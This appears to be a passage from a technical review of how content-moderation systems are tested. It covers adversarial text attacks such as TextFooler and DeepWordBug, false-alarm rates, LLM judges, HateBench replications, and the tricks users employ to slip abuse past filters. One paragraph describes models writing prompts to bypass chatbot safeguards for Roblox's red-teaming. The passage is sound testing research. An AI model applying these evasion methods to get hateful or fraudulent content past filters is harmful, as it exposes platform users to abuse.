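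Ng and colleagues also had a model write 19,802 cases in their four languages. They chose the model partly because it refused fewer of their requests, and they note that refusals can skew a test set. Native speakers found that 72% of a sample of 400 cases met every requirement. But the Indonesian cases scored an average of only 0.47 out of 1 for fitting the intended test, which is hard to reconcile with 72% of the Indonesian sample meeting every requirement. If the lower figure is right, a failure on one of these cases would often be weak evidence of which skill is missing.

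Researchers also use language models to write prompts designed to bypass chatbots' safeguards. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the games platform Roblox used such prompts to train a model that moderates chatbots. One model read the company's policies and wrote the prompts, others replied, and further models judged whether the replies broke a rule.

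Nandwana and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human experts as a reference for the judges. GPT-4o found 90.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless replies. These rates and its reported F1 score, which combines missed violations and false flags, imply that nearly one in five of the replies it flagged broke no rule. A tester who relied on a judge like this would report many failures that were not real.

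Roblox had human testers try to provoke bad replies for its test set, and three policy experts labelled each of the 2,872 cases. The set still has few cases on some topics, with only one about intellectual property compared with 124 about illegal or regulated goods.

Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, propose a more systematic way to test systems that generate text, code, pictures or video. The tester uses a fixed rule to insert a harmful phrase into a harmless prompt, and the system should then give a warning. Tan and colleagues call these checks metamorphic relations and describe three: one for program code, one for other content, and one for prompts that give the system a role. But each check uses only the answer to the altered prompt, so it works more like a HateCheck template whose label is always "harmful".

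Five small case studies found examples of inconsistent safeguards but did not measure failure rates. For instance, ChatGPT gave no warning when it used a violent phrase to name part of a program, but gave one when it put the same phrase in text inside the program. A warning is not always the right response. Someone programming a word list for a moderation system has to include offensive words, and a system that warned about every one would pass the test but get in that programmer's way.

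One case study uses differential testing, on the assumption that a design tool should apply the same policy to pictures and video. The tool refused to make a violent video but produced a violent picture. However, the two prompts were worded differently, and in an earlier case study the tool had accepted the same video prompt without a warning. The tool may simply have answered differently on different runs.

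## How many of the failures found are real?

A failing test can be a false alarm for several reasons. The change may have altered the meaning, as in the "cheap shelters" message, or left a string like "By chp mbrlls hr", which few readers would recognise as an advertisement. Sometimes the seed had the wrong label. Suppose somebody labelled the question "Which umbrella survives a storm?" as an advertisement, and the filter wrongly flagged it too. If the filter then correctly passes a reworded copy, the tester records a failure.

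The input may also be one the software would never receive in use. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that the pixel noise in many image tests rarely occurs in real life unless a camera malfunctions. They consider such tests more relevant to security than to ordinary performance. Unrealistic inputs are less of a concern for a moderation system because people can type anything they like, so odd-looking text is a fair test as long as readers still understand it.

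### Where the 44% figure comes from

Huang, He and colleagues (2022) give an often-quoted estimate in *AEON* that 44% of test cases for text are false alarms. They tested BERT models on five datasets using four methods, including BAE and the particle swarm attack. The models had to judge the sentiment of reviews, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions mean the same thing. Of 8,000 test cases, 3,262 appeared to show an error.

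The researchers randomly sampled 100 of these failures for each dataset. Three people did the model's labeling task on each of the 500 texts and rated how natural the text was and how well it kept the original meaning. A failure counted as a false alarm if the majority label differed from the one the test assumed. False alarms made up 44% of the sample, with a sampling margin of error of about four percentage points.

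The 44% is therefore a share of the reported failures, not of all test cases. The paper's abstract is unclear about this, and Wang and colleagues repeat the looser version when they introduce MTTM. *AEON* also gives the number of real errors among the 8,000 cases as 1,435. But 1,435 is 44% of the 3,262 reported failures, so it must be the number of false alarms. The real errors would then number about 1,827, or 23% of all test cases. This is a rough projection, because the sample took equal numbers from each dataset regardless of how many failures each had produced.

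The share of failures that are real also depends on how the test cases are generated. The particle swarm attack checked meaning only through its dictionary, and in one film review it replaced "powerful" with "terrible". Human raters judged that 71% of the sampled texts had changed in meaning and 57% were unnatural, while only 15% had neither problem. At least 27% must have changed in meaning without changing their label, which is possible because a review can lose a detail and still be positive.

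Some of the 44% could come from mislabelled seeds. In 66 of the 500 cases, people chose a different label from the seed's even though they rated the meaning as much the same. Either a wrong original label or a careless reader would produce this pattern. Huang and colleagues had two experienced annotators recheck these cases.

They then built a filter, also called AEON, which gives each test a score for meaning and another for naturalness. The meaning score is

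similarity = 0.1 × lowest local similarity + 0.2 × average local similarity + 0.7 × similarity of the full texts

The local similarities compare about five words or word pieces around each change. Without them, a single changed word would hardly affect the score of a long text. Context also matters because words like "charged" and "indicted" are near-synonyms only in legal use. One test changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about an iPhone. To judge naturalness, the filter hides each word in turn and uses BERT to estimate how likely that word was in its place.

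Keeping only tests that scored well on both measures cut the share of failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. The researchers appear to have set the cut-off scores using the same human ratings, so the filter could do worse on new tests.

### How stricter limits affect success rates

For *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues, the team behind the TextAttack toolkit, asked people whether TextFooler and the genetic attack had preserved the meaning of reviews, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

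A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's texts and about a third of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. The abstract's figure of 38% matches TextFooler's average over five datasets. Rates on individual datasets ranged from 20.1% to 61.2%, so the average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with stricter limits. Each new word had to be at least 0.9 similar to the one it replaced, the whole sentence had to be at least 0.98 similar to the original, and the change could not introduce a grammar error. People now rated preservation of meaning at about 4 on average. The success rate against BERT fell from 85.0–95.1%, depending on the dataset, to 5.3–14.8%.

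The drop does not show what share of TextFooler's original successes were false alarms, because the researchers ran the attack again from the start. Limits this strict probably also exclude some good synonyms.

Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. Removing only that limit raised success to between 52.9% and 87.1%. TextFooler's output often contained bad grammar, but the attack's success depended little on it, since removing the grammar check raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

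The same experiments show that the genetic attack has a better search method than TextFooler. Under TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's own search. Under the strict limits, the genetic search succeeded 12.0% of the time and TextFooler's 10.6%. TextFooler had seemed far ahead in earlier results because its limits were looser. It still needs far fewer queries, with 77 per text under its own limits compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

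### Pictures that turn into something else

Image tests can change their label as well. Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators, including DeepXplore, on classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. All the digit seeds showed a 5, and all the object seeds showed a pizza. The generators kept only pictures that the classifier no longer labelled as a 5 or a pizza. Then 220 people said what the pictures showed, two per picture, and the researchers left out pictures on which the two disagreed.

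Only 38% of the house-number pictures that people recognised as a digit still showed a 5. In most of the others, the classifier was correct to change the label, though the new label may still have been wrong. The generator Sinvad alters the compressed description that another model turns into a picture. People accepted 90% of its house numbers as valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, and one had clearly become a 1.

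In the other tasks, the label stayed correct more often, averaging about 79% across the generators for recognisable handwritten digits and 93% for recognisable objects, though each generator had made only 20 object pictures.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each compresses a picture and rebuilds it with a network trained on the same data as the classifier. If the rebuilt picture is poor, the original was probably unlike the training data. On average, the validators accepted 84% of the pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time.

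This agreement covers only whether a picture is valid, meaning that it shows some digit or object from the task. The validators cannot detect that a 5 has become a well-formed 1. They also treat unfamiliar pictures as unrecognisable. For example, they rejected almost all the black-and-white house numbers made by one generator, DeepJanus, although people accepted 61%. On everyday objects, the validators accepted every picture, although people accepted only 60% of those from Sinvad.

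### A filter based on entailment

More recent filters for text check meaning directly. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "I sold ten red umbrellas" entails "I sold umbrellas", but not the other way round. In their 2026 study of compact language models, Chen and Besenk required entailment in both directions, so that a change could neither add a claim nor drop one. They also limited the loss of fluency. A variant x′ of a text x had to satisfy

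min( P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x) ) > 0.08

log( perplexity(x′) ÷ perplexity(x) ) ≤ 0.3

A separate model estimates the two probabilities. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here GPT-2. The second condition lets perplexity rise by up to 35%.

The entailment threshold is very low, at 0.08, so a variant can pass when the model gives only a 9% probability that it entails the original. Chen and Besenk chose this threshold by looking at how many failures survived at each value, not by asking people which variants had kept their meaning. A strict threshold would have rejected variants from one of their methods, which tones words down. For example, "The acting was good" does not entail "The acting was superb", even though both are praise.

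The 20 configurations tested combined four ways of choosing a word with five ways of changing the text. When a language model did the rewriting, 3.70% of the variants changed the classifier's answer and passed the filter. The average for three mechanical methods, which delete or insert words by a fixed rule, was 1.61%. The paper's main result, that explanation-guided testing finds 2.30 times as many verified failures, comes from comparing these two rates.

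Most of that gain comes from the rewriting, not from the explanations, which rank words by importance. When a language model toned words down, the ranking raised the rate only slightly, to 4.63%. When a language model inserted words, the ranking raised the rate from 2.67% to 2.76%, which could easily be chance.

The inserted words can change a sentence's meaning. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", with an entailment score of 0.65. Many readers would now call the sentence negative, but the test would record a failure if a classifier did the same. Another example, scored 0.78, changes a "masterpiece of cinema" to "a masterpiece, despite being a disaster to some". That is still mostly praise, but it adds a claim that the original does not support. Both examples would pass even if the entailment threshold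 were eight times as high as the one used.

Chen and Besenk had people check 383 pairs of texts. Two or three people, on average, judged each pair, and their agreement was moderate (0.50, where 1 is perfect). The results for label preservation cover 297 pairs. The entailment check had accepted 189 of these, and people judged that 179 of them (94.7%) had kept their label. It had rejected the other 108, but people judged that 66 of those had also kept their label. Without any filter, the rate would have been 82.5%. The check removed most of the bad variants, but also many good ones.

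The full filter was less reliable on mechanical edits. In the table, a text is valid if people found it fluent and thought its label still held. All figures are percentages of the variants.

| How the text changed | Accepted by the filter | Valid according to people |
|---|---|---|
| A language model removed or toned down a word | 80.6 | 74.1 |
| A language model inserted a word | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| A fixed rule put a word at the start | 47.8 | 23.9 |
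| A fixed rule deleted a word | 37.5 | 19.3 |
| A fixed rule inserted a word at random | 31.4 | 8.6 |

If the filter is too generous to the mechanical methods, the advantage of language-model rewriting may be larger than 2.30.

A more serious problem with the 94.7% figure is that it covers all accepted variants, while a tester cares about the few that changed the classifier's answer. False alarms are concentrated among those few, because a good classifier changes its answer when the meaning changes. Of 1,000 variants in which a language model has toned down the most important word, the filter would accept about 806, and about 46 of those would count as verified failures. If 5.3% of the accepted variants really changed their label, that is about 43 variants. If the classifier labelled all 43 correctly, they would still be counted as failures, so 43 of the 46 would be false alarms.

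This is a worst case, not an estimate. The 5.3% is based on ten texts pooled across all the methods, and some of those ten may be annotator mistakes. But when real failures are this rare, even a small error rate in the filter matters, and it matters more as the tested software improves. A tester would learn more by having people check a sample of the verified failures.

### Can a language model replace the human judges?

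Checking by hand is slow and, for hate speech, unpleasant. In their replication of HateBench, a 2025 benchmark for hate-speech detectors, Becker and colleagues read samples of ten altered texts that had got past a detector. Apart from paraphrases, 70% to 100% of the texts in each sample were as hateful as before. Of ten paraphrases that got past Perspective, four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group. Ten texts are enough to reveal this problem but too few to measure how common it is.

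Becker and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as a judge to label the new texts. They first tested it on the original HateBench texts, which people had already labelled. The judge matched 86.4% of the 7,838 human labels. Of the 1,066 mismatches, 748 were texts that people had labelled harmless and the judge labelled hateful. Overall, the judge mislabelled about 18% of the harmless texts and about 8% of the hateful ones.

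The mismatch rate varied widely with the language model that wrote the texts. It was 6.2% for GPT-3.5 and 28.9% for OPT, an older model from Meta. On a new sample that the researchers labelled themselves, the judge agreed with them on 87.6% of the texts, but the mismatch rate for OPT was 36%. Smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense, which may be hard for anyone to label. The judge's accuracy also varied with the group a text was about. Its F1 score was 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.754 for texts about Asian people, so a comparison of detectors across groups would partly reflect differences in the judge's accuracy.

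A judge biased towards labelling texts as hateful may still label a text hateful after an attack has accidentally removed its hateful meaning. The test then wrongly counts a detector's correct decision to let the text through as a failure. In a test for over-moderation, the same bias would hide real errors, because the judge would also label as hateful the harmless texts that the detector wrongly flags.

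The judge may also be biased towards related software. OpenAI's own moderation model ranked first among the detectors on texts labelled by GPT-5-mini, but the detector TweetHate was slightly ahead on texts labelled by people. Becker and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's detector did well on the first set because an OpenAI model had also labelled it. The comparison does not prove this, because the two sets contain different texts.

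### How the choice of seeds can inflate success

Even with perfect labels, a success rate depends on which seeds the tester starts from. The original HateBench study attacked 120 hateful texts that three detectors had all flagged. For OpenAI's older moderation model, the researchers selected texts scoring above 0.055, but counted an attack as successful if the resulting text scored below 0.37.

A text with a score of 0.20 could therefore serve as a seed and count as a success without being changed. Becker and colleagues found that six of the 120 texts (5%) did so. Others may have started just above 0.37, where a small change is enough to produce a success.

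They drew 120 fresh seeds from the same dataset, this time with the same thresholds for selection and scoring. Across 12 comparisons covering two of the detectors, success rates averaged 6.2 percentage points lower than on the original seeds. The ranking of the attacks by success rate hardly changed, so the selection of seeds mainly affected how high the rates were.

The mismatch may not explain the whole gap. One of the two detectors, TweetHate, had a threshold of 0.5 at both stages. The fresh seeds could still have been harder to get past it, since every text now needed a higher score from OpenAI's model and was perhaps more openly hateful. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that chance is another possible explanation. A success rate of 80% measured on 120 texts has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Their statistical test found the gap significant, but it treated the 12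 comparisons as independent, although they all came from the same two sets of seeds.

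## Why do general methods fall short on moderation systems?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave three reasons for building a testing tool specifically for text moderation. Most testing tools for language software replace words with synonyms, such as "like" with "love", so the altered text usually still contains the offending word and the filter still catches it. Tools that alter characters mostly make ordinary typing errors, which are a small part of what people do to evade a filter. Many of the test cases that general tools produce are also false alarms. Other researchers object that general attacks put too much emphasis on hiding their changes, or need more access than a commercial service gives.

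Two groups have since run standard attacks on moderation services, so some of these claims can be checked.

### Do synonym swaps leave the offending word in place?

An attack like TextFooler ranks words by their effect on the classifier's score, so it should reach the offending word early. Finding a substitute that lowers the score and keeps the text offensive is harder, and one may not exist.

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 120 hateful texts written by language models to attack three detectors that had flagged all of them: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and the open-source TweetHate. They altered the texts with TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, and also had a language model paraphrase them. In 2026, Becker and colleagues repeated the attacks on the same texts, on 120 others from the same dataset, and on 120 from a newly generated one. OpenAI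 had retired its older model by then, so they attacked the newer one.

The table shows success rates in per cent for the original study and the fresh texts. In the second row, TextFooler could not change words that name a group of people.

| Attack | Perspective, 2025 | Perspective, fresh texts | OpenAI older model, 2025 | OpenAI newer model, fresh texts | TweetHate, 2025 | TweetHate, fresh texts |
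|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.6 | 88.3 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| TextFooler, group words fixed | 85.2 | 76.7 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 95.2 | 92.8 |
| PWWS | 93.3 | 84.2 | 90.3 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| TextBugger | 84.9 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 69.4 |
| DeepWordBug | 78.2 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| Paraphrase | 82.4 | 79.8 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 83.3 | 79.8 |

TextFooler, which replaces whole words, leads in every column. On the newly generated texts, it succeeded 91.7% of the time against Perspective, 96.5% against OpenAI's newer model and 97.5% against TweetHate. PWWS also replaces whole words, but it did worse than paraphrasing against both OpenAI models. These results only partly support the conclusion of both studies that attacks on whole words work best.

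Shen and colleagues also hid each word in turn in 1,000 texts to see which words the detectors relied on. The most influential were mostly names for groups of people or disparaging words such as "inferior", "burden" and "weak". TextFooler tended to replace these same words, so it does find the offending word, at least when that word is an ordinary adjective with many near-synonyms.

Replacing the name of a group can also remove the hate, though, so three annotators read altered versions of 30 texts for each attack and detector. They counted a text as equally hateful if it was still hateful and aimed at the same group. Becker and colleagues did the same with ten texts per attack and detector, all made from the original 120. The figures are again percentages.

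| Attack | Perspective, 2025 | Perspective, 2026 | OpenAI older model, 2025 | OpenAI newer model, 2026 | TweetHate, 2025 | TweetHate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 73.3 | 80 | 92.6 | 70 | 85.7 | 90 |
| TextFooler, group words fixed | 95.4 | 100 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| PWWS | 71.4 | 70 | 83.3 | 80 | 76.9 | 90 |
| TextBugger | 84.6 | 70 | 88.5 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepWordBug | 76.0 | 90 | 87.5 | 80 | 81.0 | 90 |
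| Paraphrase | 34.8 | 30 | 44.4 | 70 | 39.1 | 80 |

The 2026 figures are very rough. If eight texts in a sample of ten are equally hateful, the true share could be from about 45% to 97%.

Multiplying the rates in the two tables gives an estimate of how many attacks really worked. Against Perspective in 2025, the unrestricted TextFooler got 96.6% of the texts through, and 73.3% of those were still equally hateful, so about 71% of the attacks worked. With group words fixed, 85.2% got through and 95.4% of those were still equally hateful, or about 81% overall. The restriction gets fewer texts through but finds more real failures in the moderation system. By Becker and colleagues' count, it requires about a third more queries.

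False alarms were also less common in the 2025 study than the often-quoted figure of 44%. On average, about 17% of the altered texts were no longer equally hateful, excluding paraphrases and the restricted version of TextFooler. The 44% came from other tasks, such as judging reviews. The label may be harder to change for hateful texts because they can lose much of their detail and still be hateful.

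Contrary evidence comes from shorter texts. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, attacked a classifier of toxic tweets. TextFooler succeeded only 10.4% of the time and PWWS 9.9%. Two other attacks that replace words did much better on the same tweets, so much depends on where the substitutes come from. BERT-Attack, which gets them from a language model, reached 56.8%, and the particle swarm attack, which gets them from the HowNet dictionary, reached 66.9%.

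A likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that toxic tweets often depend on a swear word or slur, for which a list of synonyms contains few useful replacements, while the HateBench texts are longer and use more ordinary vocabulary. The HateBench texts are also all machine-written, so neither study shows how well TextFooler would work on long hateful posts written by people.

The synonym argument seems to hold for some attacks on short, explicit messages, but not in general. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, two word-replacement attacks fooled an abuse detector 65.0% and 47.8% of the time.

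### Did OpenAI's newer model fix the problem?

The cleanest comparison uses the original 120 texts, which both OpenAI models faced:

| Attack | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| TextFooler, group words fixed | 95.5 | 82.5 |
| PWWS | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| TextBugger | 83.3 | 77.2 |
| DeepWordBug | 72.8 | 71.1 |
| Paraphrase | 93.9 | 92.0 |

Becker and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about five percentage points, which is the average size of the differences regardless of direction. Because TextFooler became slightly more successful, the average net drop is 4.2 points. For comparison, rerunning the attacks on Perspective and TweetHate typically changed the results by about one point.

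The 13-point drop for the restricted TextFooler is the most interesting result, because its texts nearly always keep their hateful meaning. Only 70% of the checked texts from the unrestricted attack were still as hateful as the originals, so Becker and colleagues suggest that the newer model was right to let through some of the texts counted as successful attacks.

The comparison used the same cut-off score, 0.37, for both models. Their scores may not be comparable, so part of the drop could come from the newer model giving higher scores in general. The version tested dates from September 2024, before HateBench appeared, so the improvement is probably not a response to its results.

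With 120 texts per set, differences of a few points are hard to tell from chance. But the newer model is clearly easy to fool, since even DeepWordBug, the weakest attack, got two-thirds of the fresh texts past it.

### How much of what users do is a typing error?

Wang and colleagues base their second argument on the 121 messages in their sample that annotators thought the writers had altered on purpose. Their percentages correspond to 144 uses of eleven tricks, so some messages used more than one. The most common trick, with 44 uses, was replacing a word with one that sounds like it, such as "nite" for "night". Abbreviation had 19 uses, and switching to another language had 18. Only five messages swapped neighbouring letters, which is one of DeepWordBug's four operations.

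Wang and colleagues found that earlier research had covered five of the eleven tricks: look-alike characters, swapped letters, split words, added characters and language switching. These five account for 62 of the 144 uses, or 43%. Earlier research had not covered sound-alikes and abbreviations, which make up another 44%.

The sample is small, and the annotators had to guess each writer's intentions. Intentions are especially hard to judge for abbreviations because, as Wang and colleagues mention, people often shorten words just to save time.

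Chen and colleagues described real attackers differently. They drew six rules from altered messages by real users, practitioners' experience, competition reports, earlier papers and their own intuition. Five of the rules insert, delete, swap or replace a character or add a space, and the sixth adds distracting words. But they kept only rules that were common and easy to carry out without outside knowledge. A program that replaces words with sound-alikes needs a pronunciation dictionary, so this restriction may have excluded the most common trick in the other sample.

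Typing errors are still useful as tests, given DeepWordBug's success rates, but they could mislead a developer. A filter could become very good at reading "umbrellsa" and still miss "umbrellaz", and a test made only of swapped letters would not reveal that failure.

### Staying readable instead of unnoticed

Research on adversarial text inherited a goal from research on images, where the altered picture should look the same as the original. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, recommends that practical attacks be unnoticeable, keep the grammar correct and preserve the meaning. It argues that people and grammar checkers easily spot misspelt words. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still says the change must be hard for people to notice. The constraints in the TextAttack toolkit by Morris and colleagues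 can enforce such requirements.

Chen and colleagues object that somebody who posts an insult wants to get it past the filter and have people understand it. Such a person has no reason to hide the alteration. In symbols, the usual attack looks for

the smallest D(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where x is the original text, x′ the altered one, f the classifier's answer and D the distance between the texts. A person dodging a filter needs

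any x′ such that f(x′) = "allowed" and r(x′) = "violation"

where r is what a reader makes of the text. The distance has disappeared from the problem. "Buy cheap u m b r e l l a s here" is nothing like normal spelling and would probably fail a grammar check, but every reader understands it.

One example shows how the usual goal can backfire. In an offensive sentence about a toaster, PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic". These changes are easier to notice and harder to understand than a space inserted into a swear word.

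Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the meaning and using few queries above making small changes and writing grammatically. They still give some weight to the quality of the text, since spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) extend this point by asking whether a text is unsuspicious, which is a weaker requirement than being unnoticeable. The reader never sees the original, so a change that is obvious in a side-by-side comparison may raise no suspicion by itself. But a fake review still has to get past a filter without readers dismissing it as computer-written, and a phishing email has to look plausible to someone who has learned to watch for bad grammar.

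Some alterations also look more suspicious than others. One of their film reviews begins "graced with the kind of social texture". Changing "graced" to "gaced" looks like a human slip, but TextFooler's version, which ends with "usa childish comedies" instead of "american teen comedies", does not. In an earlier experiment they describe, judges correctly sorted real and TextFooler-altered sentences 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

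How much a test case may change the original text should depend on the violation. Abusive text only has to stay readable, while fraudulent text also has to look ordinary. *HateBench* studies how to get abuse past filters, yet its formal definition of an attack requires a change too small for people to notice. Its paraphrase attack rewrites the whole text, so the experiments don't follow the definition very closely.

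Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much the limits matter. When they raised the "power" setting of DeepWordBug, a general tool, from 5 to 25, which presumably allows more edits, its success rate on toxic tweets rose from 56.4% to 85.4%. That beat the 72.4% reached by their own simple, purpose-built rules, though some of DeepWordBug's heavily altered tweets may have been unreadable.

On four other datasets, covering false news, fake reviews, spam and sensitive information, their rules performed about as well as BERT-Attack or somewhat worse. Their clearer advantage was that they needed fewer queries. For sensitive information, the rules needed about 21 queries per text, compared with 141 for BERT-Attack. Both methods almost always failed on spam, with success rates of 1.1% and 2.2%.

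### Hidden internals and limited queries

Commercial services don't expose their models' gradients or the neuron outputs needed to measure coverage. The missing gradients matter little for text, because none of the attacks in the first table needed them.

Those attacks needed the detector's scores. Chen and colleagues argue that a real attacker sees only whether a message gets through, and so could not use most published attacks. This is a fair objection to calling the attacks realistic, but a weaker one to using them as tests, because a tester with an account on Perspective or OpenAI's service does receive scores.

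The number of queries is a more practical problem. In the 2025 study, TextFooler used an average of 329 queries per text on Perspective, 222 on OpenAI's model and 207 on TweetHate. PWWS used 456 to 504, and paraphrasing only 11 to 19. Shen and colleagues needed 38 seconds per text to run TextFooler on Perspective, apparently because they had a high quota. Becker and colleagues kept to the free limit of one request per second, and the same attack took 321 seconds. At that speed, 120 texts take almost 11 hours, whereas a tool that needs one query per test case would finish 120 cases in two minutes. An 11-hour wait is tolerable for an occasional audit but awkward for a developer who wants to retest after every change.

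Using a surrogate, a local copy of the detector, can reduce the number of queries to the real one. Both studies trained surrogates based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, ran TextFooler on them, and sent each finished text to the real detector once. The table shows the percentage of texts that got past the real detector. In the gradient columns, the attack also used the surrogate's gradients.

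| Surrogate and target | 2025, scores only | 2025, with gradients | Fresh texts, scores only | Fresh texts, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Perspective | 47.1 | 48.7 | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa, OpenAI | 32.7 | 37.2 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| RoBERTa, TweetHate | 49.6 | 51.3 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| BERT, Perspective | 37.8 | 38.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |
| BERT, OpenAI | 25.4 | 25.7 | 24.6 | 21.2 |
| BERT, TweetHate | 20.8 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 |

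The OpenAI figures are for the older model in 2025 and the newer model on fresh texts. Gradients raised success by an average of 1.5 points in the original study and by less than half a point on the fresh texts, where three of the six results fell.

In the original study, the copies agreed with the real detectors on 93% to 96% of ordinary texts, but at best about half of the texts altered to fool a copy also fooled the real detector. Agreement on ordinary text is evidently a poor predictor of agreement on text built to exploit one model's mistakes. TweetHate is itself based on RoBERTa, which may be why the RoBERTa copy did more than twice as well against it as the BERT copy. That pair shares an architecture, although Shen and colleagues describe their copies as having a different architecture from the target.

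The figure of one query per text also leaves out the queries needed to build the copy. Shen and colleagues trained it on about 5,800 texts, which the real detector had to label first. Attacking about 18 texts directly on Perspective takes the same number of queries, so a copy saves queries only when a test covers more texts than that. When the copy was trained on only 100 texts, the attack's success rate against TweetHate fell from 49.6% to 23.3%.

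An attack can also work without sending any trial queries. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes such an attack and tests it on detectors of toxic text, spam, disinformation and sensitive information. The number of queries required is therefore a good argument against particular search methods, but not against general attacks as a whole.

### Other languages and pictures

Both HateBench studies cover only English, and so do most of the standard text attacks. This is partly because of the resources available. The particle swarm attack's dictionary also covers Chinese, and somebody could supply other attacks with Chinese synonyms.

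Other gaps come from the writing system, because a tool that drops letters from English words would never produce some of the changes people make in Chinese. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese users split one character into two that look like its halves, so that 好 ("good") becomes 女子 ("woman"). These users also shorten phrases to the first letters of their romanised spelling, as in "YYDS" for a phrase meaning "eternal god".

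People also put text into pictures, which text attacks can't imitate. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and the Chinese platforms Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba. Their annotators judged 240 to be toxic and deliberately altered. The most common alteration was scribbling over the picture (46.3%), followed by running text from right to left (14.9%) and blurring (14.6%).

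Standard image attacks don't fill this gap. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 4/255 can't draw a line through a word, because the line would change some pixels completely. Requiring changes to be invisible excludes the most common trick in the sample. The researchers don't report how they selected the 5,000 images, so the 240 can't be used to estimate how often people do this on any platform.

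### When the label should change

Nearly all general attacks are based on the assumption that a text should keep its label if an edit preserves its meaning. In moderation, the label also depends on a policy. Suppose a forum bans advertisements for umbrellas, and a tester changes "umbrellas" to "parasols" in one of them. The meaning is close, but the forum's rule may not cover parasols, in which case the filter should let the advertisement through.

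This happened in the HateBench experiments whenever an adversarial attack replaced the name of a group. Shen and colleagues used the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers only attacks on a person or group because of who they are. An insult that no longer refers to such a group falls outside that definition. On a platform that bans all personal abuse, the same text could still be a violation, and not flagging it would be a real failure of the filter.

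The detectors don't share one definition either, although Shen and colleagues chose eight whose definitions they considered in line with their own. TweetHate's definition includes any "discriminatory" or "pejorative" speech about people, while HSBERT's puts more weight on threats and calls for violence. A reworded text that drops a threat but keeps the contempt might still count as hate under TweetHate's definition and not under HSBERT's.

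The same words can need different labels in different contexts, as with HateCheck's examples of reclaimed slurs and of hateful statements quoted in order to condemn them. A tester who adds text around a hateful sentence therefore has to make sure the added text doesn't turn the sentence into a quotation that is being condemned.

After the ordinary character and word attacks in the 2025 study, between 0% and 29% of the checked texts were no longer equally hateful. Keeping the names of groups fixed reduced that to 5% or less. This simple rule prevented most of the changes in hatefulness, but writing it required knowing the policy.

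### Which arguments hold up

Standard attacks found many failures in moderation systems, including commercial services, without using gradients, so the claim that they can't was overstated. The false-alarm argument is also weaker than the 44% figure made it look, provided the tester leaves the words the policy depends on unchanged. Query limits are a real constraint, but there are ways around them.

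The better-supported complaint is that general attacks make the wrong changes. They leave out sound-alikes, writing tricks in other languages and text in pictures. Their limits on visible change can also exclude alterations that any reader would understand. Their success rates measure how often one search program gets past a detector, so a platform can't use them to estimate how often its own users evade detection.

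## How are tests built specially for moderation systems?

Testers can avoid testing the wrong changes by studying how people alter their posts and basing tests on those alterations. Wenxuan Wang, then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, worked with several overlapping teams on four such tools. MTTM tests text filters, and OASIS tests how well filters read text inside pictures. DUO splits a message between pictures, text and speech, and MTAM alters recorded speech. All four use the same metamorphic relation, which is that if a system flags the original, it should also flag the altered copy.

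### From real messages to eleven relations

Wang and colleagues based MTTM's relations on 121 deliberately altered messages. They found these in a random sample of 2,000 messages from four public datasets of tweets, spam texts reported on a British forum, comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive Chinese posts. Three annotators decided by majority vote whether each message was toxic (abuse, spam or pornography) and deliberately altered.

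The researchers wrote a relation for each of the eleven kinds of alteration they found. Six change characters, four change words and one adds whole sentences. The table gives a harmless example of each, the number of uses in the sample, and the error finding rate (EFR) in per cent on three commercial services. Each range covers the kinds of content tested. The researchers tested Google's Perspective on abuse and pornography, and Baidu and Huawei on those two plus spam. The table has twelve rows because the researchers split added characters into two tests.

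| Change | Harmless example | Uses | Google | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character | wave → wαve | 15 | 19.4–36.9 | 28.0–51.0 | 47.2–75.9 |
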